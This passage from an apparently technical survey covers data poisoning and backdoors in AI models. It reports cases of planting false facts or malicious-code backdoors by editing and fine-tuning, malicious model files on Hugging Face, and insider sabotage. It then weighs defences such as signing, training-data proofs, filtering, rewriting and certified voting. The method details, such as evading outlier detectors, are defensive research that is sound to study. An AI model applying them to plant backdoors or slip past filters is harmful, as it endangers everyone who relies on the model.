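The French company Mithril Security used this method in 2023 to make a 6-billion-parameter model claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name of the original developer with one letter missing. On a standard benchmark, the edited model's score differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. The edit had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing would see the error. In 2024 Yanzhou Li and colleagues adapted the method to insert backdoors, with success rates of up to 100% from 15 examples.

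Fine-tuning is easier for most attackers, and it can plant more complicated behaviour. The attacker trains an existing model on poisoned examples and publishes the result, so the person who downloads it never handles the poisoned data. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person did this to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Training each one took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. The models added potentially malicious code whenever they were asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and behaved normally in every other test.

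Origin, a security company, used about 200 examples to plant a backdoor in a model with only half a billion parameters. Half of the examples were ordinary conversations about drug research, and the rest trained the model to act for the attacker when certain terms from that field came up. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* reports that fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one processor were enough to plant a backdoor in another model.

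These counts are weak evidence of what an outsider needs to poison somebody else's training run, because an attacker who does the training also chooses its settings and can start again if the first attempt fails.

### The model poisoned for under $100

In July 2026 news sites in several languages reported that the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear had poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, which makes tools for checking code. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) dates the story in The Register, a technology news site, to 16 July. Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) links to a post by Paxton-Fear on X that seems to be the original publication. The number in the post's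 address corresponds to 14 July. Semgrep published an article about the same problem on 10 July, but it doesn't describe the experiment.

According to Antipov, Paxton-Fear first ran a harmless test by training a model to write code in a different style. The model kept the new style even when told directly to revert. She then used ten examples to make the model write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the machine. The model continued to do so for new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. She found larger models easier to change than small ones.

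The cost and time are believable, given what AISLE and Origin managed with similar means. The rest is harder to assess, because Antipov doesn't name the model, say how often it produced the flaw, or compare it with the unmodified version. That comparison matters because ordinary models also write insecure code. The flaw seems to have appeared regularly and without a special trigger. If so, a routine security review of the code the model wrote would have a good chance of finding it. AISLE's backdoor would be much harder to notice because it was limited to one project.

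Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that a downloaded model is riskier than an ordinary program from an unknown source, because an expert can take a program apart and work out everything it does, but nobody can yet do that with a model's parameters. (Researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can find certain backdoors.) Semgrep acknowledges that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models.

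*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply by flyingpenguin, argues that inspection is the wrong test. A maliciously fine-tuned model is a new file with a new digital fingerprint, so it doesn't affect people who check that they have the original release, and signing the files solves the problem of impostors. With a closed model, the provider can swap the parameters at any time and customers can't check whether it has.

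Comparing a model's fingerprint with the original's can expose an impostor, but this only helps people who want the original. Many deliberately download a modified version because it is smaller, better at one task or less likely to refuse. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face labelled "abliterated", which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most come from individuals, and some have had millions of downloads. Their parameters all differ from the originals by design, so a mismatched fingerprint does not show whether they contain a backdoor. Fingerprints also fail to detect a backdoor that the original developer, or someone working there, planted before release.

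### Model files that run code

Some downloads attack the computer directly, whether or not they contain a working model. Pickle, the traditional format for saving models in the programming language Python, stores instructions for rebuilding the model. These instructions can include any command, and opening the file runs them. Newer formats store only numbers, but many models also need custom program code, and popular loading tools have a setting that lets this code run. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, identify this as a risk on Hugging Face and similar sites such as ModelScope. If the user fine-tunes the model, the code can also interfere with the training, for example by making the model memorise private data that the attacker later extracts with ordinary questions.

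Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. That is a tiny share, but attackers can make their files look popular. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that a fake OpenAI repository had topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. It installed a program that steals data. The attackers had probably inflated the download figure to make the repository look trustworthy.

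Automatic scanners miss many of these files. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models, found by the security company ReversingLabs, that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a file that did the same and was on Hugging Face for three days in March 2026. It was presented as a version of Qwen2, a language model from China, but held only 10 kilobytes of malicious instructions. It was downloaded 108 times before it was removed, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

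The security company Pluto Security found a larger campaign that began in September 2026, with 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that most of the downloads came from one repository posing as a Qwen2 test model, which had 28,412 downloads by late October and contained no model. If the user had allowed custom code, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner and removed any rival miners it found. A later version could break out of the isolated environment in which careful users run unknown software. The scanners missed the script because they were looking for known malware and dangerous file formats, and it was ordinary Python code. Hugging Face deleted the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The download count doesn't show how many machines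 were infected, and the main wallet had received only about $5,000.

These attackers wanted money or data, and nobody has reported that they altered a model. But an attacker who can run a miner on a training server has the access needed for nearly every other attack in this section. Blocking dangerous file formats and custom code would have stopped these attackers, but it wouldn't stop a coding agent whose model has learned to cause harm, because the agent runs commands as part of its job. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can both make such an agent run malicious code.

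### Sabotage from inside

The best-known insider case happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs. Online reports claimed that the interference had damaged a run with 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said these reports were greatly exaggerated and its commercial models were unaffected. The following month it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

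ByteDance has not published a technical account. Anonymous posts, which Chinese media repeated, accused the intern of hiding code in shared model files so that it ran when colleagues loaded them, and of altering colleagues' training software so that experiments failed or gave poor results. If that is accurate, no check on the training data would have helped.

The alleged sabotage caused general degradation, which is the easiest kind of damage to notice, yet the posts claimed that it went on for about two months while the team searched for ordinary bugs. An insider who used the same access to plant a backdoor would have caused no failed experiments to investigate.

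## Keeping poisoned data out: provenance, filtering and rewriting

Sabotage of the kind alleged at ByteDance relies on colleagues trusting files that someone has changed. Cryptographic records can expose such changes, but they can't show whether a web page was already malicious when a crawler first collected it. Developers therefore also filter their data and sometimes rewrite it before training.

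### Hashes, signatures and chains of records

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file's content. Changing a single letter produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer who records a dataset's hash today can recompute it next year to check whether the data has changed.

A hash doesn't show who published a file, and an attacker who replaces the file can often replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature solves this because the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends signing the original data and having whoever changes it sign the new version. It also recommends keeping the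 records in a ledger that people can add to but not edit.

A model usually consists of several large files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a single list that contains a hash for each file. The user recomputes the hashes and rejects the model if any differ. The developer should sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter the model before publication. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any format and size. Google (2025) recommends using it with Sigstore, a public signing service, so that a publisher can't give one user a different model from everyone else.

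Records can also link data to the finished weights. In simplified form, the record for training step t is

r_t = H( r_{t−1}, d_t, w_{t−1}, w_t )

where H is the hash function, d_t is the hash of the data used in that step, and w_{t−1} and w_t are the hashes of the weights before and after it. Each record depends on the previous one, so changing an early entry changes every later one.

These methods protect against later substitution, such as a new picture at a lapsed web address, an impostor's copy of a model or weights that someone edited on a shared server. They don't stop a malicious comment posted before the crawl, because it gets a valid hash and signature too. The NSA warns that users can't assume web-scale datasets are clean, and suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Because this covers only known material, a supplier could honestly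 certify it without having checked the data.

Provenance records become more useful once someone has found poisoned data, because they show which models were trained on it. Those models still need repair or retraining.

### Proving which data a model learned from

A chain of records doesn't prove that its author was honest, since a trainer could sign a list of clean data and train on something else. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that trainers save the weights at intervals, together with the data used in between, so that a verifier can repeat some of the steps and compare the results. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, which could allow forgery. If a trainer can find other data that leads to nearly the same weights, two contradictory records of the training data can both be valid. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) discusses this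 problem.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In their version, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed used in training. The verifier then checks whether the model fitted examples unusually well just after seeing them, a temporary effect of training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that this doesn't suit training whose data isn't fully known beforehand, such as reinforcement learning. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out a problem that matters more for poisoning, which is that evidence of learning from the declared examples doesn't rule out a few hundred undeclared ones.

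A zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier check a statement without seeing the data behind it, could rule them out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that one produced the other, and later answers auditors' questions about them. Such proofs are still too slow for large models. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second per training step for a network of 10 million parameters, and the largest model in the 250-document experiments had 1,300 times as many parameters.

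Liu and Sharma's system avoids proving every step. It keeps a signed chain much like the one above, but uses a compact, quickly computed mathematical summary in place of the full weights. It repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data and training program produce the recorded result. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system. The system can also check that a particular document was not used, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* had left to future research.

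If each step has a 1% chance of a check, the probability that k dishonest steps all escape is roughly

0.99^k

The chance that the checks miss every dishonest step is 0.7% if there are 500 such steps, but 90% if there are ten. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any meaningful amount of poison, but they spread the tampering evenly over the training run, whereas a dishonest trainer could concentrate it in a few steps. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples work less well when packed together, but a higher checking rate would still be safer. The fast version of the system also relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with a disguised checking program running on the trainer's own computer.

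Even a perfect proof of this kind protects only against a dishonest trainer or insider. If an outsider's poisoned comment is in the declared data, the proof correctly confirms that the model was trained on it.

### Filtering by source and by quality

The simplest filter accepts data only from sources the developer trusts. A hospital training on its own records can do this, but a developer that needs hundreds of billions of words can't restrict itself to a few reliable publishers. Graf and colleagues suggest less drastic filters. A developer could strip out comments before extracting a page's text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare two crawls of the same page and treat newly added user text as risky. Removing comments seems worthwhile because few pages have any, so little text would be lost, but it would do nothing about pages that the attacker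 owns.

Quality filters are already standard, but they measure whether a page is well written, not whether it is true. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a page with a planted comment saying that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic. The high score was due mostly to the rest of the page, which the attacker hadn't written.

### Looking for unusual examples

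An outlier detector removes examples that look unlike the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) shows how an attacker can get past five common types. One type discards the examples that are farthest from their fifth-nearest neighbour. If an attacker adds six identical examples, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so all six look more normal than almost any legitimate example.

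Other detectors discard examples that are too far from the average of their class, and a handful of copies can't shift that average much. For these detectors, Koh and colleagues solved the attacker's optimisation problem while requiring every poisoned example to stay within the detector's limits. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. The attacks worked against all five detectors, even though the defender discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, which was more than all the poisoned data.

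The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, and the models were simple linear classifiers. On a handwritten-digit task, one of the attacks had almost no effect. The detectors stopped all the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, and without their limit on distance an attacker could have moved the model as far as a single extreme value can move an average. The main lesson is that testing a filter against existing attacks is not enough, because an attack designed with that filter in mind may still succeed.

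The same has happened with language models. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters on their poisoned answers, which pass on a teacher model's fondness for a subject without mentioning it. One filter looked for unusual word frequencies, and the other used a language model to check the data for suspicious themes. Both caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word. On the subtler poison, the word filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of examples, compared with 3.6% of a clean dataset. The language model filter did worse than chance, flagging at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of the clean ones.

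The reviewing model caught more of the poison when told exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, but still at most 5.8%. Because the dataset was fully poisoned, removing a few per cent left most of the poison in place. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, and it stopped only one of four attacks. Judging each answer separately may be the wrong approach, because the preference seems to come from a slight tendency across thousands of individually harmless answers.

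*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) had similar results with a different attack, which makes a model reveal private training data. The paper mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 honest ones from a set of mathematics problems. Most of the filters, which included outlier detectors and a language model acting as judge, found none of the poisoned examples, and the best filter missed most of them. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers with nothing harmful in them.

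### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

In pretraining, the poison is also extremely rare. The largest dataset in the experiments by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. Suppose 250 are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one honest document in a thousand:

poisoned documents caught = 0.9 × 250 = 225

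honest documents discarded = 0.001 × 260,000,000 = 260,000

Only about one flagged document in 1,160 is poisoned. Checking all the flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person more than two years. The developer can throw them away but can't easily find out whether there was an attack.

This trade-off is still worthwhile for training. The discarded documents are 0.1% of the data, and ordinary quality filters already remove far more. The 25 poisoned documents left are well below the 100 that failed in every one of Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. The computation needed for a language model to read everything is a bigger drawback than the lost data. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a reviewer the same size as the new model would add about a third to the computation needed for training. A smaller reviewer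 would need less computation but would probably be less accurate.

Filters discard some kinds of legitimate documents more often than others. Many legitimate installation guides include a command to download and run a script, like the one that Hu and colleagues planted. A filter that removed all these guides would remove text that a coding agent needs to learn from.

The bigger difficulty is catching 90% of the poison. A filter might do that for pages of random characters, but the most effective poison that Hu and colleagues wrote was ordinary prose, which has few features a filter could recognise. At the rates Draganov and colleagues measured for their word filter, a developer would discard more than nine million clean documents and catch about a dozen poisoned ones.

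An attacker can also respond to filtering by planting more poisoned documents. If 2,500 reach the filter, it has to catch 96% to leave no more than 100, and if 25,000 do, it has to catch 99.6%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch almost everything, and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for closer inspection. With 5,000 examples, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand produces five false alarms, and one person could read the whole dataset in about two weeks. Reading it would expose crudely poisoned examples, but Draganov and colleagues' poisoned examples looked harmless even to the researchers who made them.

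### Rewriting the data before training

A developer can also keep every example but have a language model reword it, hoping this removes whatever made it poisonous. The developer then doesn't have to decide which examples are malicious.

Halloran and Bhatt designed a version for fine-tuning data. For each example, their system finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones and gives them to a language model as a guide to safe phrasing. It warns the model that an attacker has tampered with the example and instructs it to rephrase the example without the malicious intent. The developer then trains on the rewritten data.

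This cut the average success rate of their backdoors from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless texts left it at 40.2%. In a timed test, the whole process took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7, an increase of 38.5%. When the researchers rewrote a clean dataset and trained on it, average scores on seven standard tests didn't fall for any of the four models.

A backdoor that still works almost a third of the time is a serious risk. The test was harsh in that half of the 800 training examples were poisoned, but lenient in that the triggers were fixed words and phrases such as "BadMagic" and the attacks weren't designed to survive rewriting. Halloran and Bhatt also present a proof that adding the harmless texts makes a safe result more likely. The proof treats the rewriting model as being in either a benign or a malicious state and assumes that harmless texts are evidence for the benign one.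 Its conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, so the measured results are better evidence than the theorem.

The method also helped against poison without a trigger. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 2.1% to 72.0%. Rewriting with the harmless texts limited that share to 33.4%, while plain paraphrasing made no difference.

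Rewriting data on the scale of pretraining costs far more, but some developers already do it to turn messy web pages into better prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned data by having a language model rephrase pages in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time. The table shows how often each kind of planted content survived.

| Planted content | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
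| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| The trigger of a backdoor for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

If an attack needs a fixed number of surviving documents, an attacker who relies on random characters would have to plant about 80 times as many as before, while one who plants false claims would need only about one and a half times as many. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it also keeps any poison that works through meaning. The rule that Hu and colleagues stated in ordinary prose would probably survive for the same reason.

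Paraphrasing should work better against poison that depends on subtle choices of wording, but the evidence is mixed. After Draganov and colleagues had a different model paraphrase every answer in their datasets, GPT-4.1 still named Ronald Reagan as a favourite 60% of the time, compared with 80% when they had only removed a random tenth of the data. They describe such reductions as marginal, which understates the fall from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. In the same model, though, the figure for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so some of the variation is probably chance.

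Rewriting also requires the developer to trust the rewriting model, which produces every word that the new model learns from. Halloran and Bhatt used one of the "abliterated" models from Hugging Face. This is practical because a model that refuses to handle harmful text can't clean it up, but a backdoor in the rewriting model could poison the whole dataset.

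## Training methods that tolerate poisoned data, and what they guarantee

Filtering and rewriting both leave some poison in the data. A developer can also choose a training method that limits the effect of the remaining poison, and researchers have proved bounds on that effect for several such methods.

### Averages that resist extreme values

Ten planted values among 1,000 honest ones can move the mean as far as the attacker likes. The median, the middle value in sorted order, hardly moves, because ten extra values at the top shift it by only five places among the honest values. If the honest values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the median rises by about 0.013, however large the planted values are. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping ten at each end removes all the planted values and the ten lowest honest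 ones, so the result rises by about 0.03.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that lets an attacker move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the average it is practically zero, because a single bad value can move it any distance. For a trimmed mean it is the share dropped at each end, and for the median it is one half. But an estimate can be badly wrong well before its breakdown point. If 400 of 1,000 values are bad and very large, the median sits at the 83rd percentile of the 600 honest values, almost one standard deviation too high.

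In federated learning, the server can take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter instead of averaging the participants' updates. If 99 participants propose a change of 0.1 and an attacker proposes 490.1, the average is 5 but the median is still 0.1. Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead selects one participant's whole update. With n participants, of whom at most f are malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it, then chooses the update with the lowest total.

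El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this rule is weak when a model has many parameters. Suppose there are a million, and honest updates vary independently in each one with a standard deviation of 1. Two honest updates are then about 1,414 apart, the square root of two million. An attacker submits the average of the honest updates, but with 1,000 added to a single parameter. The distance from this update to an honest one is

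√(1,000,000 + 1,000²) ≈ 1,414

so it scores about as well as an honest update, and with a slightly smaller shift it scores better. The attacker does have to estimate the honest average, for instance by training on similar data. El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy uses a rule like Krum to select a set of updates and then combines them with a kind of trimmed mean, but it only works if fewer than a quarter of the participants are malicious. The attack by Baruch and colleagues, which hid malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones, got past Krum and the trimmed mean as well.

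These rules also work best when honest participants have similar data. An honest hospital whose patients differ from other hospitals' patients will send unusual updates. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras (2025) found in *Like Oil and Water* that recent poisoning defences, including federated ones, remove legitimate data from minority groups along with the poison. In one case this lowered their measure of performance on such groups from 55% to 41%. Methods that look for minority examples and give them extra weight also amplified the poison, raising one attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

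### Models that vote

A certificate is a proof that a prediction can't change unless an attacker alters more than a stated amount of the training data. Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain certificates in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by dividing the data into k groups, training a separate model on each group, and letting the models vote on every input.

Levine and Feizi assign each item to a group using a function of its own content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so an added item enters one group and leaves the others unchanged. If the developer instead put the first 50 items in one group and the next 50 in another, an attacker could insert one item at the top of the list and shift items in every group. Levine and Feizi also fix the order of the data within each group and the random numbers that training uses, so the same group always produces the same model. Adding or removing one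 item can therefore change only one model, and so only one vote.

Suppose there are 1,000 groups, and for one picture 620 models vote "cat", 240 vote "dog" and the rest vote for other animals. With one item, an attacker can at most turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the 380-vote lead by two.

380 / 2 = 190

After 190 such changes the vote is tied at 430 each. Levine and Feizi settle ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the picture's certificate is 190 if "cat" comes first in that order and 189 otherwise. The certificate holds however the poison is designed, because Levine and Feizi assume that a single bad item gives the attacker complete control of any model whose group contains it.

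The figure of 190 applies to items the attacker adds or removes. Replacing an item counts as a removal and an addition, and it can change two votes because the new content may belong in a different group. The same picture is therefore safe against only about 95 replacements.

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (60,000 training images), small photographs of ten kinds of object (50,000) and traffic signs (39,209). The last column is the largest number of added or removed training images for which at least half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified.

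| Task | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

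With 3,000 groups, each digit model learned from about 20 images and was wrong half the time, yet the vote was right for 93% of images because the models made different mistakes. A certificate cannot exceed half the number of groups, so more groups allow larger certificates as long as the models still mostly agree, which the photograph models do not. An ordinary network trained on all 50,000 photographs is right well over 90% of the time, so a developer would give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy for a certificate of nine images. The clean-label attack that made a network mistake birds for dogs used about 50 images, more than that certificate covers.

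The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change labels but not pictures. All the models can then share features learned from all the pictures without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided into groups. With 1,000 groups, this version classified 89.0% of the photographs correctly and certified half of them against up to 392 flipped labels.

Training takes less computation than one might expect from the number of models, because each is trained on so little data. By Levine and Feizi's figures, training the 3,000 models for digits would take about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and training the 50 models for photographs would take about 75 minutes. After training, every model still has to process every input for as long as the system is in use.

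### Newer certificates

The assumption that one bad item controls a whole model is usually far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip in each group to change its vote, then finds the combination of groups that would change the overall result with the fewest flips. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the current winner. The original method certifies the result against three flips. If changing any one vote takes 50 flips, an attacker needs 200 flips to change the four votes required, so the new method certifies the result against 199.

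On the same small photographs, ten groups with this calculation certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median image than 1,000 groups did without it. Voting can therefore use far fewer groups, but the method covers only flipped labels. The main results are also for idealised networks of infinite width, and ordinary networks need a looser calculation.

Voting also extends to networks of linked records, such as accounts and the payments between them, where items aren't independent. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows that voting still gives a guarantee if the developer assigns each link to a group based on the features of the two records it joins, so that a forged link enters only one group.

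Voting certificates don't fully protect against backdoors. If an input contains a trigger, the certificate means that the poison didn't determine the answer, but the trigger might also fool a clean model, as a tennis ball does with models trained on ImageNet. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore certifies that the answer stays the same when an attacker changes a limited number of training items and also alters the input by a limited amount. It adds random noise to the input, uses either voting or training with added noise, and demonstrates the result on the digits and small photographs.

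### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Its original purpose was to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the data. A common way to achieve it is to cap each example's influence on a training step and add random noise to the total. For two datasets that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models, the guarantee is

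P(training on one dataset gives a model in S) ≤ e^γ × P(training on the other gives a model in S)

where a smaller γ means stronger privacy. (The literature writes ε for γ, but ε stands for an error rate below.)

To apply this to poisoning, let S be all the models that contain the attacker's backdoor. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, treat a poisoned dataset as a clean one that someone has changed one item at a time. Each change can multiply the probability by e^γ, so n_p changes can multiply it by

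e^(γ n_p)

Suppose γ is 0.1 and clean training would produce such a model once in a million runs. Ten poisoned items can raise the probability to at most 2.7 in a million, which is strong protection. A hundred can raise it to 2.2%, and from 139 onwards the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. With γ = 1, it guarantees nothing from 14 items onwards. The bound weakens this quickly because each poisoned item multiplies the attacker's chances, whereas in a vote each one takes a fixed amount off the lead.

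Large neural networks are generally trained with a weaker form of differential privacy, in which the inequality may fail by a small amount δ. Ma and colleagues show that the proof then no longer rules out complete success by an attacker with enough poisoned items. In their experiments on simpler models, attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough data, but did less damage than the bound allows. The protection may be better than the proof shows, but a defender can't safely assume so, because the attacks might instead have room for improvement.

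Differential privacy has practical advantages over voting. It requires running only one model, and its guarantee covers the whole model instead of one input at a time. However, the noise it adds lowers accuracy, and a smaller γ requires more noise.

### Limits that apply to every learner

Some limits hold for any training method, however much data and computing power it uses. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that each training example has a probability η of coming from an attacker, who can choose anything. They prove that a learner can't guarantee an error below ε unless

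η < ε / (1 + ε)

The spam filter illustrates a simplified version of their argument. Suppose newsletters make up 5% of honest mail, and the filter has no prior information about whether its owner regards them as ham or spam. A training set of 10,000 messages contains 9,524 honest ones, including 476 newsletters labelled ham. The attacker supplies the other 476 messages, which are newsletters labelled spam. If the owner had wanted newsletters treated as spam, an attacker could have produced the same training set by supplying the newsletters labelled ham. No method can distinguish the two situations, so whichever label it gives newsletters, it will have a 5% error in one of them. The attacker needed 4.76% of the data, which is 0.05/1.05. In general, the attacker's share of the training set, η, has to match the share made up of honest disputed messages, (1 − η)ε, and solving for η gives the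 limit.

Accidental errors are much easier to tolerate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why random label errors don't change which rule looks best on average. If each label is wrong with probability η, a rule with true error e disagrees with the labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)e

As long as η is below one half, the rule with the lowest true error also has the fewest expected disagreements with the training labels, so a learner with enough data will find it. This fits the earlier finding that scattered wrong labels barely affected a classifier of real and fake faces.

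Learners can do better against malicious noise if they are allowed to guess at random. In the newsletter example, a filter that tosses a coin for each newsletter is wrong about 2.5% of all mail, whichever situation it is in. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that random predictions can halve the worst-case error in general, using a reasonable amount of data, which settles a question from 1999. The tolerable noise rises to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 9.1% for a 5% error. (*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives this larger figure as Kearns and Li's own limit.)

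These results concern average error on honest data, so they provide little assurance against backdoors. In the largest of the 250-document experiments, poison made up 0.00016% of the training data. Even if a learner kept the resulting error to about that rate, the best that theory allows, the backdoor could still work perfectly.

An attacker who wants one particular input misclassified can raise the error on it by far more than the fraction of training data they poison. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that, for some data, the extra error on the target grows at least in proportion to √(dη), where η is the fraction poisoned and d measures how flexible the class of models is. A hundredfold increase in d therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

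Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that depends on how hard the task is. If the best learner needs m clean examples to get an input right, then in a training set of N examples no defence can tolerate more than roughly

N / m

poisoned ones. Take a model that has to memorise the capitals of 200 countries, with one capital per training example. It needs a few hundred random examples before any given country is likely to have come up. In a training set of 20,000, each country appears about 100 times, so an attacker who alters those 100 examples controls the answer for that country, and 20,000/200 is 100. Wang and colleagues prove the rule for memorisation and two other idealised tasks. For everything else it remains a conjecture, and "roughly" hides a constant that may differ from task to task. It concerns attacks on a chosen input,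 although *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) describes how to extend it to general degradation by averaging over inputs.

If the conjecture is right, voting is already close to the best possible defence. A developer who gives each model only the m examples it needs can divide N training examples into N/m groups and certify a prediction against up to half that many changes. The way to improve the certificate is to find models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by training on automatically varied copies of each image. They could then use more groups without losing accuracy, which doubled the number of certified changes for the small photographs and more than tripled it for traffic signs.

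### Whether certificates reach the scale of language models

Text is harder to certify than a label because each token depends on the ones before it, and changing any token changes the answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes a guarantee that the text stays exactly the same from a guarantee that poisoned data can't produce a particular harmful text. The second guarantee matters more in practice, since most rewordings are harmless.

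Their largest test used an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the same 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. That is almost the maximum for 500 groups, so the copies must have been nearly unanimous. They chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Retraining only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

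A certificate of 249 poisoned examples is large enough to cover the backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages, which took between 50 and 90. Ninety examples can affect at most 90 of the 500 models, so an answer that had been unanimous would still win by at least 410 to 90, with or without a trigger in the request. The credential-stealing agent needed at least 750 examples, more than this certificate covers.

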